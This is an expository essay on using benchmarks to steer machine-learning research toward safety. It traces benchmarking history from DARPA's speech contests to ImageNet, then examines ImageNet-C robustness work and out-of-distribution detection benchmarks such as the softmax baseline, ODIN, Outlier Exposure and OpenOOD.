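# Benchmark creation as a strategy for steering machine-learning research toward safety problems

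## How a shared test comes to direct machine-learning research

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems or methods. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, and its director Dan Hendrycks have proposed also using well-designed benchmarks to draw effort to safety problems that the field neglects, on the grounds that researchers work on what they can measure. Their proposal depends on the more general claim that shared tests steer what machine-learning researchers do. That claim has some sixty years of history behind it and a fair amount of evidence, most of it from speech and image recognition, where safety hardly came up.

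### How a benchmark gathers work

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks a benchmark into four parts: a problem to learn, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a well-known dataset of handwritten digits, the problem is to name the digit in an image. The dataset is split into a training set and a test set. A learning program can use the training images, which are labelled with the right answers, in any way. Researchers then run it on the test images, which it has not seen before, because a program that had merely memorised the training images would score perfectly on those. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that the program labels correctly, and the leaderboard ranks the results. People who publish a new benchmark usually add a baseline, a simple first method whose score later methods should beat.

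Suppose one group publishes a benchmark dataset with a baseline score of 60 per cent, and a second group reaches 66. A reviewer can see the six-point gain without following the theory behind the new method. A third group that wants to claim an improvement on the second then has to report a score on the same dataset. According to Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, top scores gradually replaced theoretical novelty as the necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the main machine-learning venues. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe the original choice of dataset as often a matter of convenience or taste. Once a successful paper has used a dataset, reviewers expect later teams to use it too, even if nobody ever decided it was the right one.

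A shared test draws researchers partly because it is cheap and quick to use. One well-funded institution pays to collect and label the data, everyone else downloads the result, and a researcher can check a new idea against it within the hour. Problems that offer no such feedback attract less research. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Benjamin Recht, who likens the field to artificial evolution on a huge scale that pursues goals it can reach in small steps and neglects all others.

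Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. This happened to MNIST, which researchers came to consider overused and too easy. Some of them built a harder replacement, Fashion-MNIST, from pictures of clothing.

### From speech recognition to ImageNet

Around 1960, laboratories working on machine reading of handwriting each tested their methods on their own samples, so nobody could tell which method worked best. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had fifty people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards. According to Orr and Kang, a method that Bledsoe and Browning had reported as 78.4 per cent accurate scored only 19.6 per cent on the new data. Bledsoe then trained his program on samples from forty of the writers and tested it on samples from the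 other ten, which was probably the first documented split between training and test data. Highleyman offered to post copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete than his dataset.

Government funding made this habit systematic. The US military's research agency, DARPA, had for decades funded eminent AI researchers with few conditions, and its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to one history that Koch and Peterson cite, they gauged progress by how nervous the speakers were at grantees' meetings. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funders avoided the field until the mid-1980s, apart from one attempt in the early 1970s.

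In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe unseen recordings. The team with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. This became the Common Task Framework, or common task method, in which competitors work on one task with a public dataset and a neutral referee keeps score. According to Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, the first speech tests were planned at a DARPA meeting in the autumn of 1986, and the procedures covered both recorded speech and "live talkers".

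Koch and Peterson describe two entries in that first contest, which Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the firm BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams competed. Counting correct words was a crude measure because it ignored which words mattered to the meaning, but it settled a dispute that years of argument had not resolved.

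Here a test helped to revive a neglected problem, which is roughly what CAIS hopes for. But DARPA paid the winner as well as choosing the task, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* credits the agency's authority and resources with making the framework a norm. An academic who posts a dataset online has neither, and must rely on other researchers wanting to use it.

ImageNet, the more famous case, is a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them. It was used in a competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. The decisive contest came in 2012, when the collection had about 1.3 million photographs and a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths, or parameters, adjust during training; "deep learning" means using many layers. AlexNet's design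 was close to that of a network from 1989. The new part was training it on graphics cards, which let its makers use 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000.

Many researchers regarded neural networks as a dead end until a striking result on ImageNet, a test that everybody understood, changed their minds. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks like ImageNet the community might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, if it had accepted them at all. But object recognition was already well studied in 2012, and ImageNet changed the method researchers used on it. It is therefore a weaker precedent than people sometimes assume for moving researchers from one problem to another.

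### How much research gathers on how few tests

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, made the first field-wide count of where benchmark use goes. They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links machine-learning papers to the datasets they use, and sorted papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. After cleaning, the main analysis covered 133 tasks, 2,063 datasets and 26,691 papers. For each task they computed a Gini coefficient, the statistic that economists use for inequality of income. With n datasets, where dataset i has xᵢ uses and the average is x̄, it is

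G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

which they multiplied by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. Zero means that papers use all the datasets equally, and one means that they all use the same one.

By 2020 the median task had a concentration score of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have this score if one dataset accounted for 68% of uses and the other four for 8% each. A regression that controlled for each task's size and age estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was weaker and less certain in language tasks.

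Two further results matter to anyone who hopes to steer the field by publishing a new test. In more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8 per cent of the papers' dataset use went to datasets borrowed from other tasks. Yet in more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5 per cent of the distinct datasets in use had been built for that task. Researchers were therefore making purpose-built benchmarks, but their colleagues mostly kept using familiar ones. Image generation was an extreme case, where only 7.49 per cent of papers evaluated on datasets designed for the task. These figures probably overstate how widely new benchmarks are adopted, because they exclude datasets used only by their makers.

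The popular datasets came from an even narrower range of sources, as twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Koch and colleagues suspect that such institutions thereby shape the field's agenda, but they say that evidence for this lies beyond their study. They found that papers concentrate on a few datasets, which does not establish that any dataset drew researchers to a problem they would otherwise have ignored. Papers could also concentrate on a few datasets because labelling data is expensive or because few organisations hold the medical records that some research needs.

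Koch and Peterson come closer to a causal explanation. They combined interviews and archives with estimates of how often papers on each technique appeared between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet, while work on rival methods stayed flat, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to career prudence, since if a top score is what counts, it is safer to make a small improvement to the method that already holds it. They call the result a monoculture, with benefits and risks similar to those of growing a single crop.

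Koch and Peterson do not attribute the rise of deep learning to benchmarking alone, and rightly, since graphics cards, large datasets and corporate money arrived in the same few years. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes the relation between benchmarks and large networks as a symbiosis. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks achieve well, and the networks are so opaque that reviewers have little else by which to judge them. Companies also gained power over the research agenda. By Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, and Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

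### Why benchmarks worked

Statisticians advise locking a test set away and using it once. Machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tuned their models against them for years. By the textbook, this should have produced overfitting, where models fit the quirks of one test and do no better elsewhere, rather than reliable knowledge. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) begins with this puzzle and the critics' long list of charges. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay, he accepts the whole list of charges ("All of this is true") before asking why the practice succeeded anyway.

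His answer is that models' rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though their scores do not. A model that gets 90 per cent on one set of photographs may get far less on a similar set, but the better of two models on the first set is usually the better on the second. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, largely agree with rankings on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that was as unlike ImageNet as they could make it except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred contests on the competition site Kaggle, also supports him. Entrants could check themselves against a public ranking as often as they liked, but a separate test set, used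 once, decided the winner. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

*Position: Ideas Should Be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites contrary evidence from work on a "benchmark lottery", in which the winning method depends on the test set somebody happened to choose. The conflict with Hardt's claim is limited, because his best examples are image classifiers that all trained on the same data, and he does not extend the claim to language models. Language models train on large parts of the internet, so a weaker one may win because it trained on more material like the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Language models are also ranked by their combined results on many tests, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

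### What a ranking leaves out

Even a perfectly stable ranking shows only which method does best on the test. It doesn't show whether the test measures the property it is said to measure, which researchers call construct validity. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the field has been careless about this. The title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. ImageNet's makers spoke of mapping the entire world of objects, and GLUE's makers presented it as a test of general language understanding. Both benchmarks are finite collections that reflect what their makers could readily get, and a high score on GLUE shows success at its tasks, which falls short of understanding English.

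Raji and colleagues accept narrow tests but object to extending the common task method to abilities that nobody has defined. The method began with transcription and translation, where researchers can check a benchmark against the job it stands for. By that reasoning, a benchmark for one specified kind of failure would be easier to defend than a benchmark for "safety". But a narrow benchmark is not necessarily useful. Raji and colleagues repeat a complaint by Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher, that many in her field had tried to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

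A valid measure can also stop being a good one once it becomes a target, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Orr and Kang's history includes an example. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. The contest succeeded in attracting effort, with entrants from 186 countries, and in 2009 a team reached the mark by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never used the winning system, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company was also streaming films and cared more about what customers went on to watch than about how they rated it.

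Lotfi and colleagues worry about the research that never gets done because a field with a single measure of success abandons ideas that score badly now. If those ideas survive long enough, they can turn out to be useful for something else. The paper calls this "exaptation", a term from biology for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another, as certain jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. Around 2000, support vector machines, a rival method with attractive mathematics, did better than neural networks on benchmarks, and researchers switched to them. Neural machine translation likewise got less attention for years than older statistical systems, which had better scores and better tools.

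The argument is hard to test because ideas that disappeared leave little trace, and the examples are all of ideas that came back. Lotfi and colleagues grant that neural translation eventually proved itself on benchmarks, so they have documented only a delay, though a delay of decades is still a real setback.

Their remaining objection concerns safety directly. People must deliberate to work out the criteria for calling a system aligned or safe, whereas the answer to whether a photograph shows a dog does not depend on who is grading. Lotfi and colleagues hold that rising scores were linked to real progress on questions like the one about the dog, but that nobody has yet established this link for questions about safety. They argue that although applying the old method to safety may look cautious, it is a gamble to do so without checking for that link.

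## Two precedents in image recognition: ImageNet-C and anomaly detection

ImageNet drew researchers to a new method for a problem they were already working on. While still a student, Dan Hendrycks helped create two later benchmarks for problems that most of the field was not studying.

An image classifier that does well on clean photographs makes many more mistakes on blurred, noisy or snowy ones. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A classifier also usually names one of its categories even when the object belongs to none of them. Anomaly detection, or out-of-distribution detection, is the task of flagging such inputs. Both failures matter for safety, since a car's vision system has to work in fog, and a diagnostic system should pass an unusual scan to a doctor. Hendrycks later drew on both cases when he argued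 for benchmarks as a safety strategy.

### The corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C

By 2018 several groups had shown that noise and blur make image classifiers less accurate, but each group used its own distortions. Speech researchers had shared datasets of noisy recordings since 2000, whereas in image recognition "robustness" had come to mean resistance to adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, instead offered a standard test of robustness to ordinary distortions such as noise and blur. They hoped it would stop researchers from changing the evaluation criteria and reporting only their best results.

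Their dataset, ImageNet-C, starts from ImageNet's validation photographs, which classifiers do not see in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote 15 programs that imitate common kinds of damage:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness;
- digital: changes of contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

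ImageNet-C damages each photograph with 15 programs, each run at five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. A classifier's score is an average over all of them, whereas adversarial tests use the worst small change an attacker could make to fool a particular classifier.

Earlier work had found that networks trained on one kind of blur did not cope with other kinds. Training on ImageNet-C's own distortions could therefore raise a classifier's score without making it robust to new ones. The 2018 paper prohibited such training. The revised version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), only discouraged it and told researchers to disclose it. It also supplied four extra corruptions, including spatter and speckle noise, for tuning a method before the real test. Such guidance is uncommon. *Specification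 Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 papers that measure a property such as robustness or fairness alongside ordinary performance, and found that 59 give no advice on how developers should use the measurement.

### The mean corruption error

Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would let the hardest corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. Write E(s,c) for a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

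CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c),

with both sums running over the five severities. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. As a percentage it is 100 for AlexNet, and lower is better.

A model can lower its mCE just by becoming better at recognising objects in general. To separate that from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean photographs:

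Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassified 88.6 per cent of the photographs. ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network and a standard choice in later research, misclassified about 70.9 per cent, so its corruption error is 70.9/88.6, or 80 per cent. On clean photographs, AlexNet's error rate was 43.5 per cent and ResNet-50's was 23.9 per cent. Noise therefore added 45.1 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and 47.0 to ResNet-50's, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 47.0/45.1, or 104 per cent. ResNet-50 was more accurate on the noisy photographs, but noise raised its error rate by slightly more.

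The same happened across the whole benchmark. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error almost halved and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. Relative mCE, however, rose from 100 to 105.0, so robustness by that measure had barely changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that "our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman".

The relative measure is rather harsh on accurate models, because a classifier that starts with few errors has more correct answers to lose and the subtraction doesn't correct for this. It still showed real exceptions, such as ResNeXt-101, a large network with a relative score of 80.1 in the 2019 paper. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but had a better mCE, 73.4 against 76.7. So there was evidence that bigger networks and certain designs did better on ImageNet-C before anyone had built a method specifically for it.

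### Methods that researchers built for the test

In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019) complained that mismatches between training and test data "are commonplace, yet the study of this problem is not". Their method is a form of data augmentation, or training a network on altered copies of its images. AugMix applies three short chains of random operations to a photograph, such as rotating it or reducing its range of colours. It blends the three results with random weights, then blends that mixture with the original. The network trains on the original and two such mixtures, with a penalty for giving them different predictions. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much several probability distributions differ.

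AugMix excludes every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C's corruptions, including contrast and brightness changes, and uses no noise or blur. The paper reports that average error fell from 28.4 to 12.4 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a second method, DeepAugment. It passes each training photograph through a neural network built for another purpose, such as compressing images, after randomly distorting that network's weights and internal signals. The output still shows a recognisable dog or teapot, but with strange colours and textures. AugMix alone reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.3, DeepAugment alone reduced it to 60.4, and the two together reduced it to 53.6. ResNet-50's error on clean photographs stayed close to 24 per cent throughout,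 so this was the kind of robustness gain that had been missing between AlexNet and ResNet.

Training with both augmentations, which included none of ImageNet-C's corruptions, improved robustness slightly more than training directly on some of those corruptions. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, an independent group, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), measured how far each model's accuracy on corrupted images exceeded what its clean accuracy would predict. A ResNet-50 trained with both augmentations was 14.2 points above the prediction, compared with 13.3 points for one trained on four of the corruptions. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the augmentations worked by introducing the test's corruptions indirectly.

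In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) also criticised ImageNet-C's choice of corruptions, which includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotation, no shifting of the object and nothing that blocks part of it from view. They trained small networks on one distortion at a time, using five broad animal classes from ImageNet. A network trained on speckle noise kept 96 per cent of its clean accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary network. Training on defocus blur also protected against frosted-glass blur.

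If a model that learns to handle one type of noise can largely handle the others, then nearly half of the 15 corruptions measure only two skills, and a method that is good at both looks more broadly robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich had put rotation and shifting into a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, but it measures whether a model's answer stays the same from frame to frame, not whether the answer is right.

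### Do the gains carry over to real photographs?

A classifier's ability to handle the computer-generated fog in ImageNet-C is useful only if it carries over to other conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich had written that better results on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains", and Taori and colleagues tested this by running 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 artificial and natural test conditions. The natural test sets used unmodified images. ImageNetV2, for example, is a second collection of photographs that three of Taori's team had earlier helped to gather by following ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects in a variety of scenes.

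They began with a problem of measurement much like the one behind the relative mCE. Accurate models tend to be more accurate everywhere, so a high score on a new test set may show nothing about robustness. Taori and colleagues plotted 78 ordinary models, with accuracy on ImageNet along one axis and accuracy on ImageNetV2 along the other. After they rescaled the axes, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. That line gives the accuracy β that one would expect on the new set from a model's accuracy on the old one. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the line:

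ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ is accuracy on the new set. Suppose that models scoring 80 per cent on ImageNet usually score 68 on the new set. A model that scores 80 and then 71 has an effective robustness of three points. A model that merely moves up along the line has none, however good both its scores are.

Taori and colleagues then found that models' effective robustness on corrupted images correlated only weakly with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24) and ObjectNet (0.06). Nearly all the accurate models that were clearly above the line had been trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and even the benefit of extra data was small and unreliable. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another network trained on 300 million images had no effective robustness.

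An early version of this work had appeared online in late 2019, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* was partly a reply to it. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that existing test sets changed too many things at once, so they made four new ones that changed particular things:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs from the web that really are blurred.
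- StreetView StoreFronts has shop fronts that differ by country, year or camera.
- DeepFashion Remixed has clothes that differ in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of them is hidden.

The two augmentations together cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9 to 53.2 per cent, with almost no change on ordinary photographs of the same classes. They also helped with real blur but did very little on the shop fronts. ResNet-50's error was 27.2 per cent on North American shops like those it had trained on and 56.7 per cent on French ones. AugMix lowered the French figure to 55.4 per cent, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1. No method did better on the clothes than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

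Hendrycks and colleagues overstated the results on ImageNet-R and real blur when they called them "a resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks. On ImageNet-C's four artificial blurs, the two augmentations cut the average error from 65 to 45 per cent. On real blurry photographs, they cut it from 58.7 to 51.7 per cent, about a third as much. The sample of real photographs had only 1,000 images, and blur is the kind of damage that ImageNet-C imitates most directly.

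Taori and colleagues also overstated their case. In July 2020 the abstract of *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* reported "little to no transfer" from artificial to natural shifts. By September the wording was "often little to no transfer", and the paper had a new appendix with tests of DeepAugment and ImageNet-R. With AugMix added, DeepAugment had up to 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

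Across all models with special training or extra data, robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness on ImageNet-R, at 0.35. But among models whose makers had tried to improve robustness by means other than adversarial training, the correlation was 0.76. The correlations with robustness on still frames from videos were between 0.5 and 0.6, also much higher than for ImageNetV2.

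The two groups' measurements are mostly consistent. Training models to withstand artificial damage to images helps when the natural change affects textures and fine detail, as blur and embroidery do, but not when the scene itself is different, as with a French pharmacy. ImageNet-C is therefore a reasonable test of robustness to common corruptions, but its makers' larger claim that it indicates robustness in general did not hold up.

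### How much came from scale and data

ImageNet-A, another of Hendrycks's datasets, contains real photographs that his team selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. According to Taori and colleagues, this selection causes models weaker than ResNet-50 to score close to chance, while above ResNet-50's level, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A dataset made this way looks extremely hard when it comes out, partly because it collects one network's mistakes, and later networks make different ones.

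*The Many Faces of Robustness* reports results on all three of these tests for one network, a version of ResNeXt-101, after three kinds of training. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Training of ResNeXt-101 | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.7 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 89.8 |
| ImageNet with AugMix and DeepAugment | 20.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 88.5 |
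| A billion Instagram photographs, then ImageNet | 17.8 | 51.7 | 24.2 | 54.6 |

On ImageNet-C, the purpose-built methods beat a thousandfold increase in labelled data, a remarkable result for techniques that need so few resources. On the two tests made of real images, the extra data beat the methods by a wide margin. Some of that margin may be misleading, because people post many drawings and tattoos on Instagram, so the network may already have seen images like those in ImageNet-R during training. But more data usually helps in practice in the same way, by adding previously unfamiliar situations to training.

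*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and a ResNet-101 both scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 88.9 per cent on ImageNet-R, where the ResNet scored 37.7, and 77.1 per cent on ImageNet-A, where the ResNet scored 2.7. Nobody had designed CLIP for either dataset. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) varied the possible causes one at a time and traced the robustness mainly to the diversity of the training images, and much less to the captions or the size of the dataset.

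That result agrees with an earlier finding by Taori and colleagues, who trained models on fractions of ImageNet. Models trained on fewer photographs per class were less accurate, but no less robust than expected for their accuracy. More data of the same kind improves accuracy and robustness together along the usual trend line, and a model needs different data to become more robust than its accuracy would predict.

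The benchmarks are still in use. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large general-purpose image model from Meta, reports results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and claims the best robustness to corruptions among the models it compares. Meta trained the model to produce good all-round image features, and corruption robustness is one column in a table of several such tests. Classifiers handle damaged and unusual images far better than they did in 2018. On natural images, most of the improvement seems to come from broader training data, which companies had other reasons to collect.

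### A baseline for noticing the unfamiliar

The anomaly-detection work began two years before ImageNet-C, with a deliberately simple method. A classifier ends with a raw score z for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)).

A classifier converts raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the largest of these, here 0.67, as a sign of how familiar the input is. If that probability falls below a threshold, the system flags the input as a possible anomaly.

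A classifier's highest class probability can help separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs even when it is far too high as a measure of confidence, because only the order of the values matters. The probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91 per cent. Real digits tended to get even higher values, and the same pattern held in several tasks with images, text and speech.

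Their main measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on that order. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three photographs of cats and dogs get maximum probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and three photographs of aeroplanes get 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40. There are nine ways to pair a pet with an aeroplane:

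- the pet at 0.99 beats all three aeroplanes;
- the pet at 0.90 beats two, losing to the aeroplane at 0.95;
- the pet at 0.60 also beats two.

The pet has the higher confidence score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. Researchers don't have to agree on a threshold to use this measure, but anyone who deploys the detector still has to choose one. In this example, a threshold low enough to accept all three pets would also accept the aeroplane, whose confidence score of 0.95 is higher than those of two of the pets.

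### From the baseline to OpenOOD

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented their method as a baseline to beat, and showed that a more elaborate detector sometimes beat it. Within a year, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) published a method called ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN divides the raw scores by a large constant before the softmax and changes each input slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, which tends to have more effect on familiar inputs. In one comparison, with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the baseline also accepted 34.7 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while ODIN accepted 4.3 per cent.

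ODIN works on a network that has already finished training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training itself. Alongside its normal examples the network sees a large, varied collection of images that belong to none of its classes, and learns to be unsure about them. With K classes, the quantity that training tries to make small is

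average over normal images of [−log p(correct class)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k)].

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, 1/K, and λ sets its weight. Training on many kinds of odd image is meant to make the network's predictions less confident on new kinds too, so the training outliers came from different datasets than the test outliers. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose from about 89 to about 98 per cent.

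As methods multiplied, it became hard to tell which was best. Each team had to choose a familiar dataset, several unfamiliar ones and a network to test, and a method could look good simply because those choices favored it. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which Hendrycks co-authored, rebuilt more than 30 methods in a single code base and tested them under the same conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to full-sized ImageNet photographs and added a public leaderboard.

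OpenOOD's 2023 results separate "far" anomalies, such as pictures of textures, from "near" ones, which are new objects that resemble the known classes. With an ImageNet classifier, the 2016 baseline had an AUROC of about 85 per cent on far anomalies and about 76 per cent on near ones. ASH, one of the best later methods, reached about 96 per cent on far anomalies but only about 78 per cent on near ones. Seven years of work had made far anomalies much easier to detect but had hardly helped with near ones, and no method was best in every test.

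### Whether the anomaly tests measure the right thing

Some of the test sets were faulty. In *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined the "unfamiliar" images that researchers had been using to test ImageNet classifiers. In some of the datasets, more than half of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's classes. Detectors were therefore penalised for correctly recognising these objects and rewarded for flagging them as anomalies. Bitterwolf and colleagues published a cleaned set, NINCO, which OpenOOD v1.5 adopted as one of its two sets of near anomalies for ImageNet. Benchmarks should improve in this way, but this correction came only in 2023 and casts doubt on many earlier rankings.

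*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises an objection that cleaner data cannot meet. The softmax baseline treats low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but the two are different. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs learns which features tell them apart. If an aeroplane happens to have features that the network associates strongly with one of them, the network will classify it with high confidence. A blurry photograph that could be either animal will get low confidence, even though both animals are familiar. Methods that instead use the network's internal features assume that unfamiliar inputs will lie far from familiar ones, and Li and colleagues argue that this fails for similar reasons. In their view, larger models, more data and Outlier Exposure can reduce the errors without removing the mismatch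 between what these methods measure and whether an input is unfamiliar.

For far anomalies, it is fair to defend these methods on the grounds that they work well above chance on a wide range of data and that an imperfect alarm is better than none. But the OpenOOD figures for near anomalies look much more like what Li and colleagues would predict, since an unknown object is most likely to share features with a known class in those cases.

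The objection also bears on the choice of test. A high AUROC shows that a confidence value separated two particular datasets, not that the network can recognise unfamiliarity itself. Researchers who compete on AUROC have little reason to abandon a method whose scores keep improving slightly.

### Did the tests cause the research?

Research effort certainly followed in both cases. By 2025 the ImageNet-C paper and the softmax-baseline paper each had several thousand citations. Citation counts are weak evidence, because many papers cite a benchmark in passing, but some of the work shows the tests' influence in its design. ODIN measured its success directly against the 2016 baseline. AugMix chose its operations to avoid ImageNet-C's corruptions, which would have been unnecessary if the benchmark had not existed. All six AugMix researchers listed Google or DeepMind as their affiliation, so the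 problem had attracted researchers from the leading companies as well as from universities.

However, Hendrycks himself co-wrote much of the best-known work, including the softmax baseline, Outlier Exposure, ImageNet-C, AugMix, DeepAugment, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and OpenOOD. An energetic researcher who creates a benchmark, proposes methods for it and recruits collaborators might well have advanced the subject without the benchmark. ODIN and the many outside methods in OpenOOD are better evidence that a benchmark can influence researchers unconnected to its creator.

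Even in these two cases, no study has separated the effect of the benchmarks from other influences on research. Deep learning was growing very fast in these years, interest in self-driving cars was high, and adversarial examples had already made robustness a fashionable topic. Some of the researchers who worked on ImageNet-C would presumably have studied corrupted images anyway, though their results would have been less comparable. Isolating the benchmarks' effect would require measuring how much work similar problems attracted without a benchmark.

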